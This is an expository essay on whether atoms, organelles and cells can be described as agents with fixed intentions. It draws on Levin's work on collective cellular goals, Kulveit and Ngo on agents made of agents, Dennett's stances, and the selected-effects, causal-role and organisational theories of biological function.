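# Parts, wholes and their goals: whether atoms and organelles can be described as agents with fixed intentions

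## The argument and the concepts it uses

An agent, in the broad sense common in biology and philosophy, is a system whose behaviour people explain or predict by ascribing goals to it. Humans are the standard case. Many biologists extend the word to bacteria and single cells, social theorists extend it to firms and states, and a few writers extend it to molecules and atoms. People consist of cells, cells contain organelles such as mitochondria, and organelles consist of atoms, so anyone who uses the word this widely has to explain how the goals of a whole relate to the goals of its parts, if the parts have any. This question comes up in the philosophy of mind and of biology, in the theory of social groups, and in agent foundations, a young field that looks for a general account of goal-directed systems.

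A familiar sceptical argument is that the purposes of organisms must be an illusion, because molecules have no purposes and cause everything an organism does. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, thinks this argument fails once someone spells it out, since atoms also lack consciousness and emotions, yet nobody concludes that people lack them. One can also start from the constancy of the parts and reach almost the opposite conclusion, that there are intentions at every level and further ones at the top.

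### The argument in five steps

A woman runs down a street on Monday to catch a train and on Tuesday to get away from a dog. On both days, the mitochondria in her leg muscles do the same work of making ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel.

1. Each part does the same thing in all circumstances. An atom obeys physical law, and a mitochondrion makes ATP.
2. So an observer at a higher level can describe each part as an agent with one fixed intention, which it always carries out.
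3. Meanwhile the macro variables of the whole (roughly, its large-scale properties) change, and among them is what the whole pursues: the train on Monday, distance from the dog on Tuesday.
4. So the whole's goal is not the goal of any part. No mitochondrion is trying to catch a train.
5. So larger agents, including those that people belong to, may have goals that their parts do not represent.

This argument has no single canonical statement. Its steps appear separately, in literatures that often have other purposes.

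Step 2 takes its most literal form in Promise Theory, a framework that treats every system as a collection of autonomous agents. Atoms, cells, humans and machines can all be agents, according to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026). In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) defines intent as a "persistent and coherent behavioural bias", which shows up as a stable probability distribution over times much longer than a single observation, and he expressly declines to reserve the word for humans and higher animals. On that definition, most of step 2 follows from step 1, since anything that always does the same thing has a persistent bias. The exception is the phrase "always carries out", because a promise, which in this theory is an agent's signal of its intent, guarantees nothing. Burgess also warns against reading too much into the vocabulary, since for a molecule, accepting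 a promise may amount to docking with another molecule. He does expect something like the contrast between steps 1 and 3, though. Elementary agents have few internal degrees of freedom and will tend to take their inputs uniformly, while humans and animals choose much less predictably.

Marvin Minsky, who explained the mind as a society of simple agents, makes a milder version of the claim. He writes in *Heterarchies* that in a hierarchy "each agent has only a single job to do". He adds that hierarchies do not always work, because two agents that need each other's skills cannot both be on top.

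The usual example for steps 4 and 5 is a termite mound. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that it may be unreasonable to model one termite as having the goal of building the mound, yet that goal may predict the colony's behaviour very well. *The origins of societies*, a book chapter on insect colonies, points out that none of the builders had a picture of the finished mound beforehand, and that a body likewise grows from the rule-governed actions of millions of cells without anything like a blueprint. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, generalises this in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022). He argues that the most effective collectives arrange for their subunits to do the right thing "with no comprehension of the larger-scale ...".

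The extension to groups of people is more tentative. *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* treats ant nests and beehives as the agreed examples of an organism made of organisms, but qualifies the comparison for humans. Jan Kulveit, who wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents, is bolder and includes firms with their departments and states with their citizens among his examples. He wants the theory to allow different beliefs and goals at different levels.

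The blog post *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* comes closest to setting out the whole chain in one place. Its author reports another researcher's ideas from memory and warns that the report may be wrong. The post sorts things into tools, which design or selection has shaped for some purpose but which have no goal; simple agents, which have a single fixed goal; and complex agents, which trade off several goals. It counts atoms and ribosomes as tools (and presumably mitochondria too), so step 2 fails for them. Step 2 holds for bacteria and thermostats, which are simple agents. The author lists as a mystery how the goals of simple agents add up to those of a complex one. For example, a person may want to read a good book, but nothing about their white blood cells suggests that wish.

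### What changes and what stays fixed

Most of the difficulty sits in step 3, and some vocabulary helps.

A level is a way of describing a system using a particular set of variables, which can be coarser or finer than those of another level. One can describe the runner by the position of every atom in her body, by the chemical condition of each cell, or by her speed and direction. Some authors use the word for something more concrete. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), Babcock and McShea work with hierarchies of nested entities, in which the larger entities direct the smaller ones. The two usages usually pick out the same levels, but only in the second usage are levels part of the system itself, however someone describes it.

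A macro variable is a quantity that one can compute from the states of many parts, such as a temperature, the number of heads on a worm, or the runner's speed. If *s* lists the states of all the parts and the relations between them, a macro variable is a function *M = m(s)*. Step 3 assumes that the runner's goal is a variable of this kind. That is plausible, but nobody can write down the function that returns "catch the train" from the states of her cells.

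Supervenience is the claim that the whole cannot differ in any respect unless some state or relation of its parts differs too. In the notation above, the same *s* always gives the same *M*. So if the runner wants different things on Monday and Tuesday, something in her differs between the two days. (Philosophers who think that what a person has in mind depends partly on her surroundings would include the train and the dog among the things that could differ.) Supervenience does not specify which parts differ. The difference may lie wholly in her brain, with the mitochondria in her thighs unchanged.

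The last distinction here is between rule and state. A part's rule fixes how it responds to each input, and its state is the condition it is in now. For each part one can write

new state = *f*(old state, input),

where *f* is the rule. When the runner speeds up, her muscle cells spend ATP faster, more of the spent form reaches the mitochondria, and they make new ATP faster. Their output has changed, and so has their chemical state. The rule that ties output to supply and demand has not.

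The argument therefore requires the rules *f* to stay fixed while the states change, and the macro variables to change because the states do. Step 3 cannot mean that the parts' states and relations stay fixed too, because then *s* and *M* would also stay the same, and the runner would never stop chasing her train. On this reading, steps 1 and 3 are compatible, and much of the apparent paradox disappears.

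Whether the rules change, however, depends on the level at which they are described. After months of training, a muscle cell responds differently to the same nerve signal because its proteins have changed. This is a change of rule in a description of cells, but a change of state in a description of molecules. The claim that the rules never change holds without exception only at the level of physical law. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, argues that the difference that matters for living things is between systems that stay within a fixed set of rules that comes from outside and systems that can physically rebuild the constraints under which they work. If that is right, step 1 holds for atoms but becomes less secure with each level above them.

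### Functions, goals and stances

Step 1 wrongly treats the atom and the mitochondrion as constant in the same way. A mitochondrion has a function, something it is for, though theorists disagree about whether this depends on design, past selection or its contribution to the whole. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, quotes a definition of a biological function as a process that a system *A* carries out at level *n* and that influences a process of a system *B* at level *n* + 1, where *A* is a component of *B*. Here the mitochondrion is *A*, and the muscle cell that uses its ATP is *B*. According to the same review, atoms and molecules considered simply as physical things have no function.

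A mitochondrion can fail to perform its function. Cyanide, for example, stops it from making ATP, even though every atom in it still obeys physical law. So "always carries out" in step 2 is false of the mitochondrion, and it is true of the atom only because nothing an atom could do would count as failure.

A goal is a condition that a system tends to bring about from different starting points and by different means. A runner whose usual street is closed takes another, and if she twists her ankle she may hail a taxi. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) similarly holds that ascribing agency implies that many different initial states lead to equal final states. Ball compares a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's whole path, but predicting much about the pigeon requires taking into account that it does not want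 to hit the ground.

Ball adds that whether the pigeon's brain literally represents this goal is a separate question. To represent a goal is to have an internal state that carries information about it and guides behaviour by it. The argument shifts from having a goal to representing one, since step 4 concerns whose goal it is and step 5 concerns what the parts represent. An employee can know the firm's sales target and work to it all day without caring whether the firm meets it, so a part can represent a goal that it does not hold as its own. Step 4 also has a gap, because it needs all of the runner's parts to lack her goal and the mitochondria show only that some do. Her brain is also a part of her, and some of its cells presumably carry the information that the train leaves in four minutes.

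The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and most writers on this subject use his terms. The physical stance uses physical laws, as when we predict that a rock will slide down a slope. The design stance uses what the thing is built to do. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats Dennett's example of a traveller who sets the alarm clock in a motel and relies on it to wake him without thinking about its mechanism. The intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. If a woman thinks her train is about to leave and wants to be on it, we can predict that she will run. The physical stance is the natural choice for an atom in the runner's thigh, the design stance for her mitochondria, and the intentional stance for the runner herself.

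Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), reads Dennett as counting any object as an intentional system if one can usefully predict its behavior by assuming that it will act rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs. The assumption has to be useful, and saying that an electron intends to obey Coulomb's law predicts nothing that the law does not already predict.

### Where the three main views leave the argument

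Those who hold that parts at every level are agents accept the word "agent" in step 2 but mostly object to "fixed". Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, urge biologists to see cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. *TAME* describes the components of complex agents as competent problem-solvers in their own smaller domains, and a problem-solver does not do the same thing in all circumstances. The dispute therefore also concerns step 1. Promise Theory, which extends to atoms, raises a further difficulty at step 5. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II), Scaling of agency, semantics, and tenancy* (2015) points out that a bank has no interface apart from its sub-agents, so a promise by the bank must somehow be a promise by its components.

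On the second view, parts have functions and only wholes have goals. Step 2 is then false, because a mitochondrion has the function of making ATP but intends nothing. Step 4 is true, but only trivially, because the parts have no goals at all. Step 5 loses most of its support, because people in a firm do have goals, and what is true of parts without goals is a poor guide to what is true of people. Some biologists would go further than this view. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that talk of agency adds nothing even for whole organisms, since feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

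If agency depends on the description, step 2 can stand, because it requires only that an observer *can* describe a part as an agent. Step 4 is then a problem, because it compares the goal of the whole with the goals of the parts as if these goals existed regardless of who is describing them. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* puts it as "Observers produce agents". We can still ask, at each level, whether ascribing a goal improves our predictions. Kulveit applies this test to collectives, to distinguish a real superagent from several agents who happen to be in the same place, and he concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

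## The view that parts at every level are agents

Michael Levin's case for this view begins with the thermostat. A thermostat repeatedly compares a room's temperature with a set point and, if the room is too cold, runs the heating until the two match. In *TAME*, Levin calls simple regulating circuits like this the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He argues that human purposes evolved from something simpler, so a simplest version must exist, and that a loop that restores a set point after a disturbance is an ideal candidate. On this account, a system is an agent to the degree that it can do this, and the degree rises with the size of the states it can restore and the variety of obstacles it can get past.

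### Set points larger than a cell

Levin claims that groups of cells regulate anatomy, which is bolder than the uncontroversial claim that single cells regulate themselves. A salamander that loses a leg regrows it from wherever it was cut, and growth stops when the leg is complete. Levin (2019) gives further cases in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*. When experimenters displaced the eyes, jaws and other organs of tadpoles, the tadpoles still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once the arrangement was right. In a developing kidney, about ten cells normally form the ring of each tubule. When experimenters made the cells much larger, single cells bent round on themselves and formed tubules of the same diameter.

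Both cases show signs of a goal, since the tadpoles reach the usual result from an unusual starting point and the kidney reaches its usual result by unusual means. Levin attributes these set points to the tissue because no single cell has a face or a leg length.

To compare such different systems, Levin introduced the "cognitive light cone". In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or be affected by it without a signal travelling faster than light. Levin's cone is the region of space and time containing the states a system can measure and work towards. Its size depends on the scale of the system's goals, not the range of its senses. A dog can see the moon, but the moon lies outside its cone because the dog cannot try to do anything about it.

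Levin's examples from the two papers line up roughly like this:

| System | What it works to bring about | How far this reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical circuit in a cell | Some quantity stays within its range | The inside of the cell |
| Single cell | Its own metabolism and survival | Its immediate surroundings, with very little memory |
| Tissue | A leg of the right length, an organ in good repair | A whole organ, for up to a century in humans |
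| Dog | Events in its neighbourhood | Less than several miles, and less than two weeks ahead |
| Human | Anything from a meal to the future of the planet | Decades ahead, and sometimes the whole planet or beyond |

Levin says that ordinary body cells work to maintain a body over decades, but that a dog has no concern for what happens in two weeks. Taken literally, this means the dog's liver looks further ahead than the dog. The time axis seems to combine two different measures, how long a process keeps running and how far ahead it anticipates. A thermostat, for example, can work for thirty years without anticipating anything that far ahead. Measured by anticipation, which seems to be what Levin has in mind for animals, a tissue belongs much nearer to the single cell. Levin's account of a tissue's reach in space is better supported, since tissues do correct errors far larger than any one cell.

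### How cells become a larger agent

A lone cell measures conditions at its own surface. In a tissue, channels called gap junctions join neighbouring cells and let electrical signals pass between them. A cell in the middle now receives filtered information about events at the edge, and all the linked cells can draw on the same information. Together they can respond to a quantity that none of them could measure alone, and for Levin this sharing is what makes them one larger agent. (His flatworm experiments test whether a change in the electrical signals also changes the anatomy that the cells build.)

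McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, describe what happens when the sharing breaks down early in life. A young bird embryo is a sheet of thousands of cells. If an experimenter scratches the sheet, islands of cells lose contact until the scratches heal, and each island starts to form its own embryo, which results in conjoined twins or triplets. The number of embryos therefore depends on which cells are in contact at the time, and not on genes alone. This is good evidence for Levin's claim about where one whole ends and another begins, but weaker evidence that the whole is an agent, because a scratch could equally well divide a process that has no goals.

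Levin argues that cells in a body are exactly as selfish as free-living ones, but the self they look after is bigger. In cancer, it shrinks back to the single cell. He also suggests how cells come to serve this larger self. He defines stress as a system's response to the gap between its present state and its set point. When an organ is in the wrong place during development, its cells may give off stress signals. Other cells use the same molecules for their own stress, so they can lower it by helping to close the gap. The cells in the organ's way then have a reason to move aside, although nothing in them specifies where the organ should end up.

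Levin thinks that a larger agent changes which options are easy for its parts, and the parts then take the easiest one. His everyday example is a person who locks the fridge at night and hides the keys. At midnight she is hungry but too lazy to look for them, so she takes the easiest option and leaves the fridge locked. This serves her goal of better health, which she cares about less at midnight than she did in the afternoon.

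Levin writes that anyone who looks closely enough at any decision sees only mechanism, with each part doing the only thing it can do as a physical system. So a part may seem to have one fixed intention because the observer has watched it under only one set of options. Levin's explanation works even if every component follows a fixed rule, so it does not by itself show that the components are agents. To show that, he needs a separate argument that they solve problems of their own.

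### How far down Levin takes the scale

Levin's argument is practical. He ranks systems by the easiest way of changing what they do, which he calls their persuadability. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its mechanism, but one can change what a thermostat does by resetting its set point, without knowing how it will get there. One can train an animal with rewards and give a person a reason. Trainers have taught pigeons to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts, which would be hopeless to attempt by steering individual neurons. Levin thinks that if methods from higher up the ranking work on a system, we should accept that it belongs there.

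Levin applies this test well below the level of the cell. Gene-regulatory networks are sets of genes that switch one another on and off, and biologists usually treat them as purely mechanical. Studies of models of these networks found several kinds of learning, including association, which led him to suggest that carefully timed doses of a drug might train the real ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, have since tried to quantify such comparisons by defining biological intelligence as the efficiency of a search through a space of problems.

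Networks of molecules are therefore on the scale. Levin is less definite about organelles. He asks whether mitochondria, whose ancestors were free-living organisms, have true preferences about their own condition or that of their host cell, but he does not answer. He takes the lack of agreement about such cases as a sign that no sharp line exists.

Levin's position is less clear below the level of living things. In the 2019 paper, the first tiny goal-seekers are biochemical circuits inside cells. According to *TAME*, "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics", which would include atoms. McMillen and Levin give the example of a bar magnet moving towards another magnet as simple goal-directed behaviour. But Levin also says that a thermos does not know whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition does better than thermodynamics. The magnet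 should fail the same test, since the laws of magnetism predict its movement, and so should a single atom. McMillen and Levin also acknowledge that the magnet stops at the first obstacle, and they reserve intelligence for systems that look for a way round. The case for putting atoms on the scale therefore depends on a general thesis about physics, since Levin's practical test gives no reason to include them.

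### Kulveit's requirements for a theory

Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo reach a similar view by starting at the larger scale of people, firms and states. Both came to the question through AI safety research, but most of their examples involve people.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told Daniel Filan that he counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance describes it briefly and efficiently, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse". Game theory provides mathematics for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Kulveit thinks nothing nearly as good exists for the relation between an agent and the agents inside it, and he compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory.

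Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object. If employees have beliefs and goals in the theory, the firm must have them too, and so must an industry made of firms, with no level singled out as the one with the real agents. The theory must also be able to describe ordinary situations, including those where one level has wishes about another, such as a firm wanting its staff to be more loyal. It must also represent goals and beliefs explicitly. He rejects Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant and others for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, partly because its objects have no goals.

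Kulveit's hardest case is a cult whose members approve of what they are doing and whose preferences match the cult's aims. He thinks the members have lost some of their agency to the group, but under a theory based only on whether preferences agree, the cult would count as perfectly harmonious. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable. He wants a theory that can distinguish the two cases.

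Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, covers only the step from the members up to the group, and the result is typically something like a contract rather than another agent. It also has no easy way to express what the group wants its members to become. Markets do better because traders set the price and the price also changes what traders do. Kulveit objects that buying and selling are too narrow a channel. Market participants who also make private deals behave differently, and Filan adds that people in a firm talk to each other and give advice. Kulveit would also like to describe people who sabotage themselves, and he worries that parts with little computing power lose out in a pure market.

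Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience which holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea can make the expectation correct by picking up the cup. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as normal body temperature, so firmly that the brain cannot revise them and the body has to act. A fixed prediction is effectively a set point, so Kulveit's preferred starting point is close to Levin's. Active inference appeals to him because it expresses nearly everything, at every layer, as one type of thing, roughly a belief. He does not claim that it yields the theory he wants yet.

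*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) meets the same-type requirement in a simpler way. Its agents are probability distributions over outcomes, and the utility of an outcome *o* for agent *i* is the logarithm of the probability that *i* gives it, *U*ᵢ(*o*) = log *P*ᵢ(*o*). One way to combine two agents is to multiply their probabilities, each raised to the power of a weight β, and rescale so that the results add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

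*U*(*o*) = β₁*U*₁(*o*) + β₂*U*₂(*o*) − log *Z*,

where *Z* is the rescaling factor. Up to a constant, the utility of the whole is the weighted sum of the utilities of its parts. The whole is again a probability distribution, so one can combine it with others in the same way, as many times as one likes. The formula goes only upwards, though. It contains nothing for what the whole wants its parts to become, so Kulveit's firm still cannot wish for more loyal staff.

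### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo objects to the weighted sum, which is standard in economics because a theorem by John Harsanyi derives it from assumptions that look mild. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get and value every slice equally. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions, so the formula above assigns them the same probability. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer fair shares, although Alice and Bob may want it to.

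Critics have answered that the example depends on every slice having the same value. If the tenth slice matters less than the first, a weighted sum does divide the cake, and ideal bargainers could do no better with any other method. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but replies that real ones have an incentive to lie about what they want before the merger and to break the agreement if they do badly afterwards. He therefore wants the parts to agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. In a complex agent, the parts might bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. One could then treat the betting odds as the whole's beliefs and the vote results as its goals.

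Ngo calls this a coalition, and he set out the assumptions behind it in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with a general drive to make the agent's goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect their bargaining positions without dominating the result. A goal that secured its place early can keep its influence even when it is no longer among the cleverest parties. Ngo thinks this is why his childhood goals still affect what he does.

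Ngo sees the same pattern at other scales: in people, who honour commitments to their younger selves, in companies, and in countries. The United States, for example, began as a coalition of states and has been balancing their rights against central power ever since. He also argues more generally that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will learn ways to avoid or win such conflicts. He therefore thinks active inference is incomplete, because it describes agents that cooperate internally and compete only with outsiders, which gives one level a special status. He wants a scale-free theory, one that holds in the same way at every level, so he prefers the term "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical". A theory of three layers that do three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free, whereas coalitions typically divide into smaller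 coalitions.

Ngo calls all this speculative. His examples are a person's desires, a company and a country, which all involve human minds. It is not surprising if bargaining looks similar in all of them, and the similarity is weak evidence about cells. The general argument does not extend far down to smaller parts either, because it applies to goals that can learn. A mitochondrion's function of making ATP has no obvious way to learn to bargain with the nucleus.

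### Whether minds consist of agents

One commenter on Kulveit's dialogue thinks that a single human mind "is modeled very poorly as a composite of multiple agents". The commenter says the idea has been around since Minsky and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. One can describe a mind that way, but the description is of little use. Filan is not sure he accepts this view either.

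Kulveit accepts the view because it seems to describe something familiar. He wants to reduce the risks from AI, he likes good tea, and he wants time with his partner. Some people let one part suppress the others, as in a dictatorship, while he tries to make it worthwhile for each desire to belong to the whole. Ngo's post adds that it is hard to describe inner conflict without crediting the parties with some awareness of their situation. Both replies show that the language of subagents comes naturally, but the commenter's complaint was that it adds nothing to the explanation. Answering that would require an example of behaviour that a model with subagents predicts and a model with one agent and several competing motives does not. Neither Kulveit nor Ngo gives one.

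Even if the commenter is right, the objection weakens Levin's view only to a limited extent. Kulveit and Ngo mostly divide a mind into motives, while Levin divides a body into cells and tissues, and a desire for tea is not a component of a person in the way that a neuron is. Treating cells as agents could therefore be useful even if treating motives as agents is a mistake. Likewise, a successful theory of inner bargaining would not show that organelles are agents.

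### A scale with no bottom

A more general worry is that if agency is a matter of degree and the scale has no lower limit, calling something an agent conveys almost nothing about it. Levin replies that the useful question is how much agency a system has and of what kind, which experiments can answer. The amount can be negligible, as with the thermos. He adds that every attempt to draw a line between agents and non-agents runs into intermediate cases. In evolution, parents without true preferences do not suddenly produce offspring that have them. Engineers can already combine living cells and robotic parts in any proportion, and no percentage of living cells marks the point where real cognition begins.

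These are good arguments against a sharp line, but they do not show that the scale has no bottom, since a gradual decline can still reach zero. Levin's intermediate cases also run from parent to offspring, or from embryo to adult, with only a small difference between neighbours, and neither series runs from wholes to parts. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of personal research notes, interprets Levin as saying that if a system's agency has the score *x*, its parts have the score *x* − ε, with ε relatively small. But it takes only about six steps to get from a person to an atom, through organs, tissues, cells, organelles and molecules. If a person scores 100 and an atom close to zero, the average step is about 17 points, which is not small. Levin can avoid this problem by giving up the even steps, since nothing else in his account depends on them. Without them, however, we can infer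 little about the agency of the parts from the agency of the whole.

Others restrict which parts count as agents. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell takes agency to be the capacity to act for reasons of one's own and ascribes it to all living organisms, which includes bacteria but not atoms. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo, who supports the scale-free view, suggested a stricter criterion in conversation. He proposed that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. This report is second-hand, and its writer says it is only how they understood him. But it fits Ngo's own post, where he calls situational awareness plausible for high-level subagents, such as those corresponding to broad worldviews, and "less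 and less plausible" for lower-level ones.

This criterion would exclude organelles. A mitochondrion makes more ATP when the cell uses more, but it does not withhold ATP to get better treatment from the cell. Ordinary cells would probably fail too, since sensing and correcting a local condition does not amount to strategy. If so, Ngo and Levin disagree about most of the parts that Levin calls agents. Both say that agency works alike at many scales, but for Ngo this would hold only above some level of sophistication. Because strategic awareness itself comes in degrees, his criterion sets a higher threshold for agency but not a sharp one.

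## The view that parts have functions and only wholes have goals

Biochemists routinely break cells open, collect the mitochondria and put them in a test tube. Given fuel, oxygen and the spent form of ATP, the mitochondria still make ATP, although nothing in the tube will use it. Those who think that only wholes have goals can explain this without saying that mitochondria have goals. On their view, a mitochondrion's function is to make ATP, and its structure makes it do so even when the ATP serves no purpose.

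### Doing a job and intending it

Step 2 of the argument treats perfect regularity as a sign of intention. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda looks for nearly the opposite. He holds that a system acting for the sake of a goal would have acted differently if the goal had required it, and also if its goal had been different. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had.

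A mitochondrion does badly on this test. Its output varies with supply and demand, but it has no other way to supply energy when the usual one fails, and it keeps working in a test tube, where no cell needs the energy.

Functions and goals are alike in that a system can fail at either. The cheetah can lose the gazelle, and a mitochondrion poisoned with cyanide fails to make ATP. An atom cannot fail in this way. Cyanide works by binding to an iron atom in an enzyme that the mitochondrion needs in order to use oxygen, and the iron behaves just as chemistry predicts. If an atom ever did something that the accepted laws forbid, physicists would revise the laws.

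Fulda's test, however, does not exactly separate parts from wholes. White blood cells called neutrophils chase bacteria, which try to escape much as the gazelle does, and Fulda counts the chase as purposive. He says the same of DNA repair and protein folding, which happen at a smaller scale. Someone who reserves goals for wholes can reply that a cell is itself a whole relative to its organelles. But then a person contains trillions of things with goals, and "whole" no longer means the top level. The view is more plausible for organelles and atoms than for cells.

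### Three theories of function

Nobody designed mitochondria, so philosophers have to explain why making ATP counts as a mitochondrion's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists what most of them want from an explanation: a function should help to explain something, differ from a lucky benefit (noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for), and allow for malfunction.

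Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Christopher Boorse found cases that meet this definition but don't seem to be functions. In one, a scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, yet nobody would call that its function.

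Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by requiring the "because" to refer to natural selection. On their selected-effects theory, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to favour them. Cells whose mitochondria made plenty of ATP left more descendants, so making ATP is the function of the mitochondria in those descendants, including any that cyanide has disabled. The ancestry of mitochondria complicates this account, because the bacteria from which they descend made ATP for themselves. Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the theory counts only recent selection, which has favoured supplying ATP to the cell.

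On this theory an atom has no function. Atoms do not reproduce, and no iron atom exists because earlier iron atoms did something useful. Selection favoured cells that build an enzyme with a place for iron, and any iron atom can fill it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, count it among the theory's strengths that it excludes merely physical systems. They mainly object that a function in this sense reveals nothing about what the part does now. A perfect copy of a mitochondrion that formed by chance could supply a cell with ATP and still have no function.

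In Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole, such as a muscle's capacity to contract. Mitochondria contribute by supplying ATP. An iron atom can have a function too, since it helps to pass electrons to oxygen in the enzyme that cyanide blocks. But it has this function only inside a system, and only relative to a capacity that someone has chosen to explain. If someone chose to explain the capacity to age instead, leaking the reactive molecules that damage cells would be a function of mitochondria.

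Cummins also rejects the demand that a theory of function allow for malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart that circulates too little blood to sustain life because it has a hole in its inner wall. For Cummins, this heart lacks the function of circulating enough blood. On his account, a poisoned mitochondrion likewise lacks the function of making ATP, so the account can't support the claim that organelles, unlike atoms, can fail.

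Mossio and colleagues want a theory that covers both why a part is there and what it currently does. They begin with systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame holds the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so the burning produces the flame and the flame sustains the burning. They call such a loop organisational closure. The flame's components still have no functions, because they all contribute to it in one undivided way. A living cell makes distinct structures that sustain it in distinct ways. Its membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentrations, for example, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins that decay and need replacing. On this organisational account, a part has a function if and only if

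1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system,
2. the organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the part, and
3. the system makes several different parts that contribute in different ways.

A mitochondrion meets all three conditions, since it supplies ATP to a cell that makes most of the mitochondrion's proteins and has many other working parts. An atom fails the second condition. Stars made the runner's iron atoms long before there were any cells, and she got them from food. A part can meet the first condition without being indispensable everywhere. Mature human red blood cells have no mitochondria and make ATP without oxygen, but mitochondria still have a function in a muscle cell, which uses them to maintain itself.

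| Theory | Function of a mitochondrion | Function of an iron atom inside it | Can the part fail at its function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Making ATP, because selection favoured earlier mitochondria that did so | None | Yes |
| Causal role | Whatever it contributes to the capacity under study | Passing on electrons, relative to what the enzyme can do | No, a part that stops contributing just lacks the function |
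| Organisational | Making ATP, because this sustains the cell that sustains it | None, because no organism makes its own atoms | Yes |

The organisational account may depend on history more than it appears to. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez point to what parents pass on to their offspring. A sperm cell does little to maintain the man who produced it, so the organisation it helps to maintain must span more than one generation. Artiga and Martínez argue that the account then has the same structure as Wright's.

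None of the three theories requires a part to contain a state that stands for the result. A mitochondrion can therefore have a function in the full sense without intending anything, so the fact that it has a function does not support step 2.

The organisational account has a theory of goals that assigns them to the whole. For Mossio and colleagues, the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable conditions in which it can exist. This fits the view that only wholes have goals, but it defines goals narrowly. Catching a train is not a condition of the runner's existence, and a hunger striker pursues a goal that threatens his existence. The wholes can also be larger than organisms. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, concede that symbioses and ecosystems might achieve closure and so have purposes. They think closure outside biology is highly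 unlikely, a stricter position than the one that admitted the candle flame. Justin Garson still objects that many simple non-living systems meet the definition.

### Tools, simple agents and complex agents

Most theories of function leave open at what level above atoms goals first appear. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, has tried to explain the whole progression from physics to minds. The division into tools, simple agents with one fixed goal, and complex agents with several comes from *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, which retells his ideas from memory. Wentworth's own outline of the *Atoms to Agents Proto-Lectures*, about six hours of filmed conversation with Eli Tyre, mentions simple agents but not the threefold division, so the division may be the reteller's. Wentworth also planned to write up the material, but the series "never came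 together" (johnswentworth, 2023, *From Atoms To Agents*).

The retelling adds rules about what can contain what. Tools consist of other tools, all the way down to atoms. Simple agents consist of tools and sometimes other simple agents, and complex agents can contain all three. A series of agents within agents has to end because structures cannot contain equally complex structures forever. This is a fair argument that there is a lowest agent, at least if the parts keep getting simpler, but it does not show where that agent is. The post itself treats viruses as a borderline case.

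Atoms are poor examples of tools, because neither design nor selection has shaped an iron atom for any purpose. It would be more accurate to call them the material of tools, as the selected-effects theory also implies. The post counts a thermostat as a true agent acting of its own will, but Fulda calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative, because their designers chose them. The post also treats staying in existence as a trivial goal that might not count, but it is the basic goal in the organisational account.

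The post's classification shifts with context, as its author admits. Yeast may be a simple agent on its own scale and is a tool to a baker. A crowd of people, each a complex agent, can become a simple agent in a stampede. A river could be described as an agent that wants to reach the sea as fast as possible. These cases matter because the view under discussion is correct only if a mitochondrion is a tool no matter who is looking at it.

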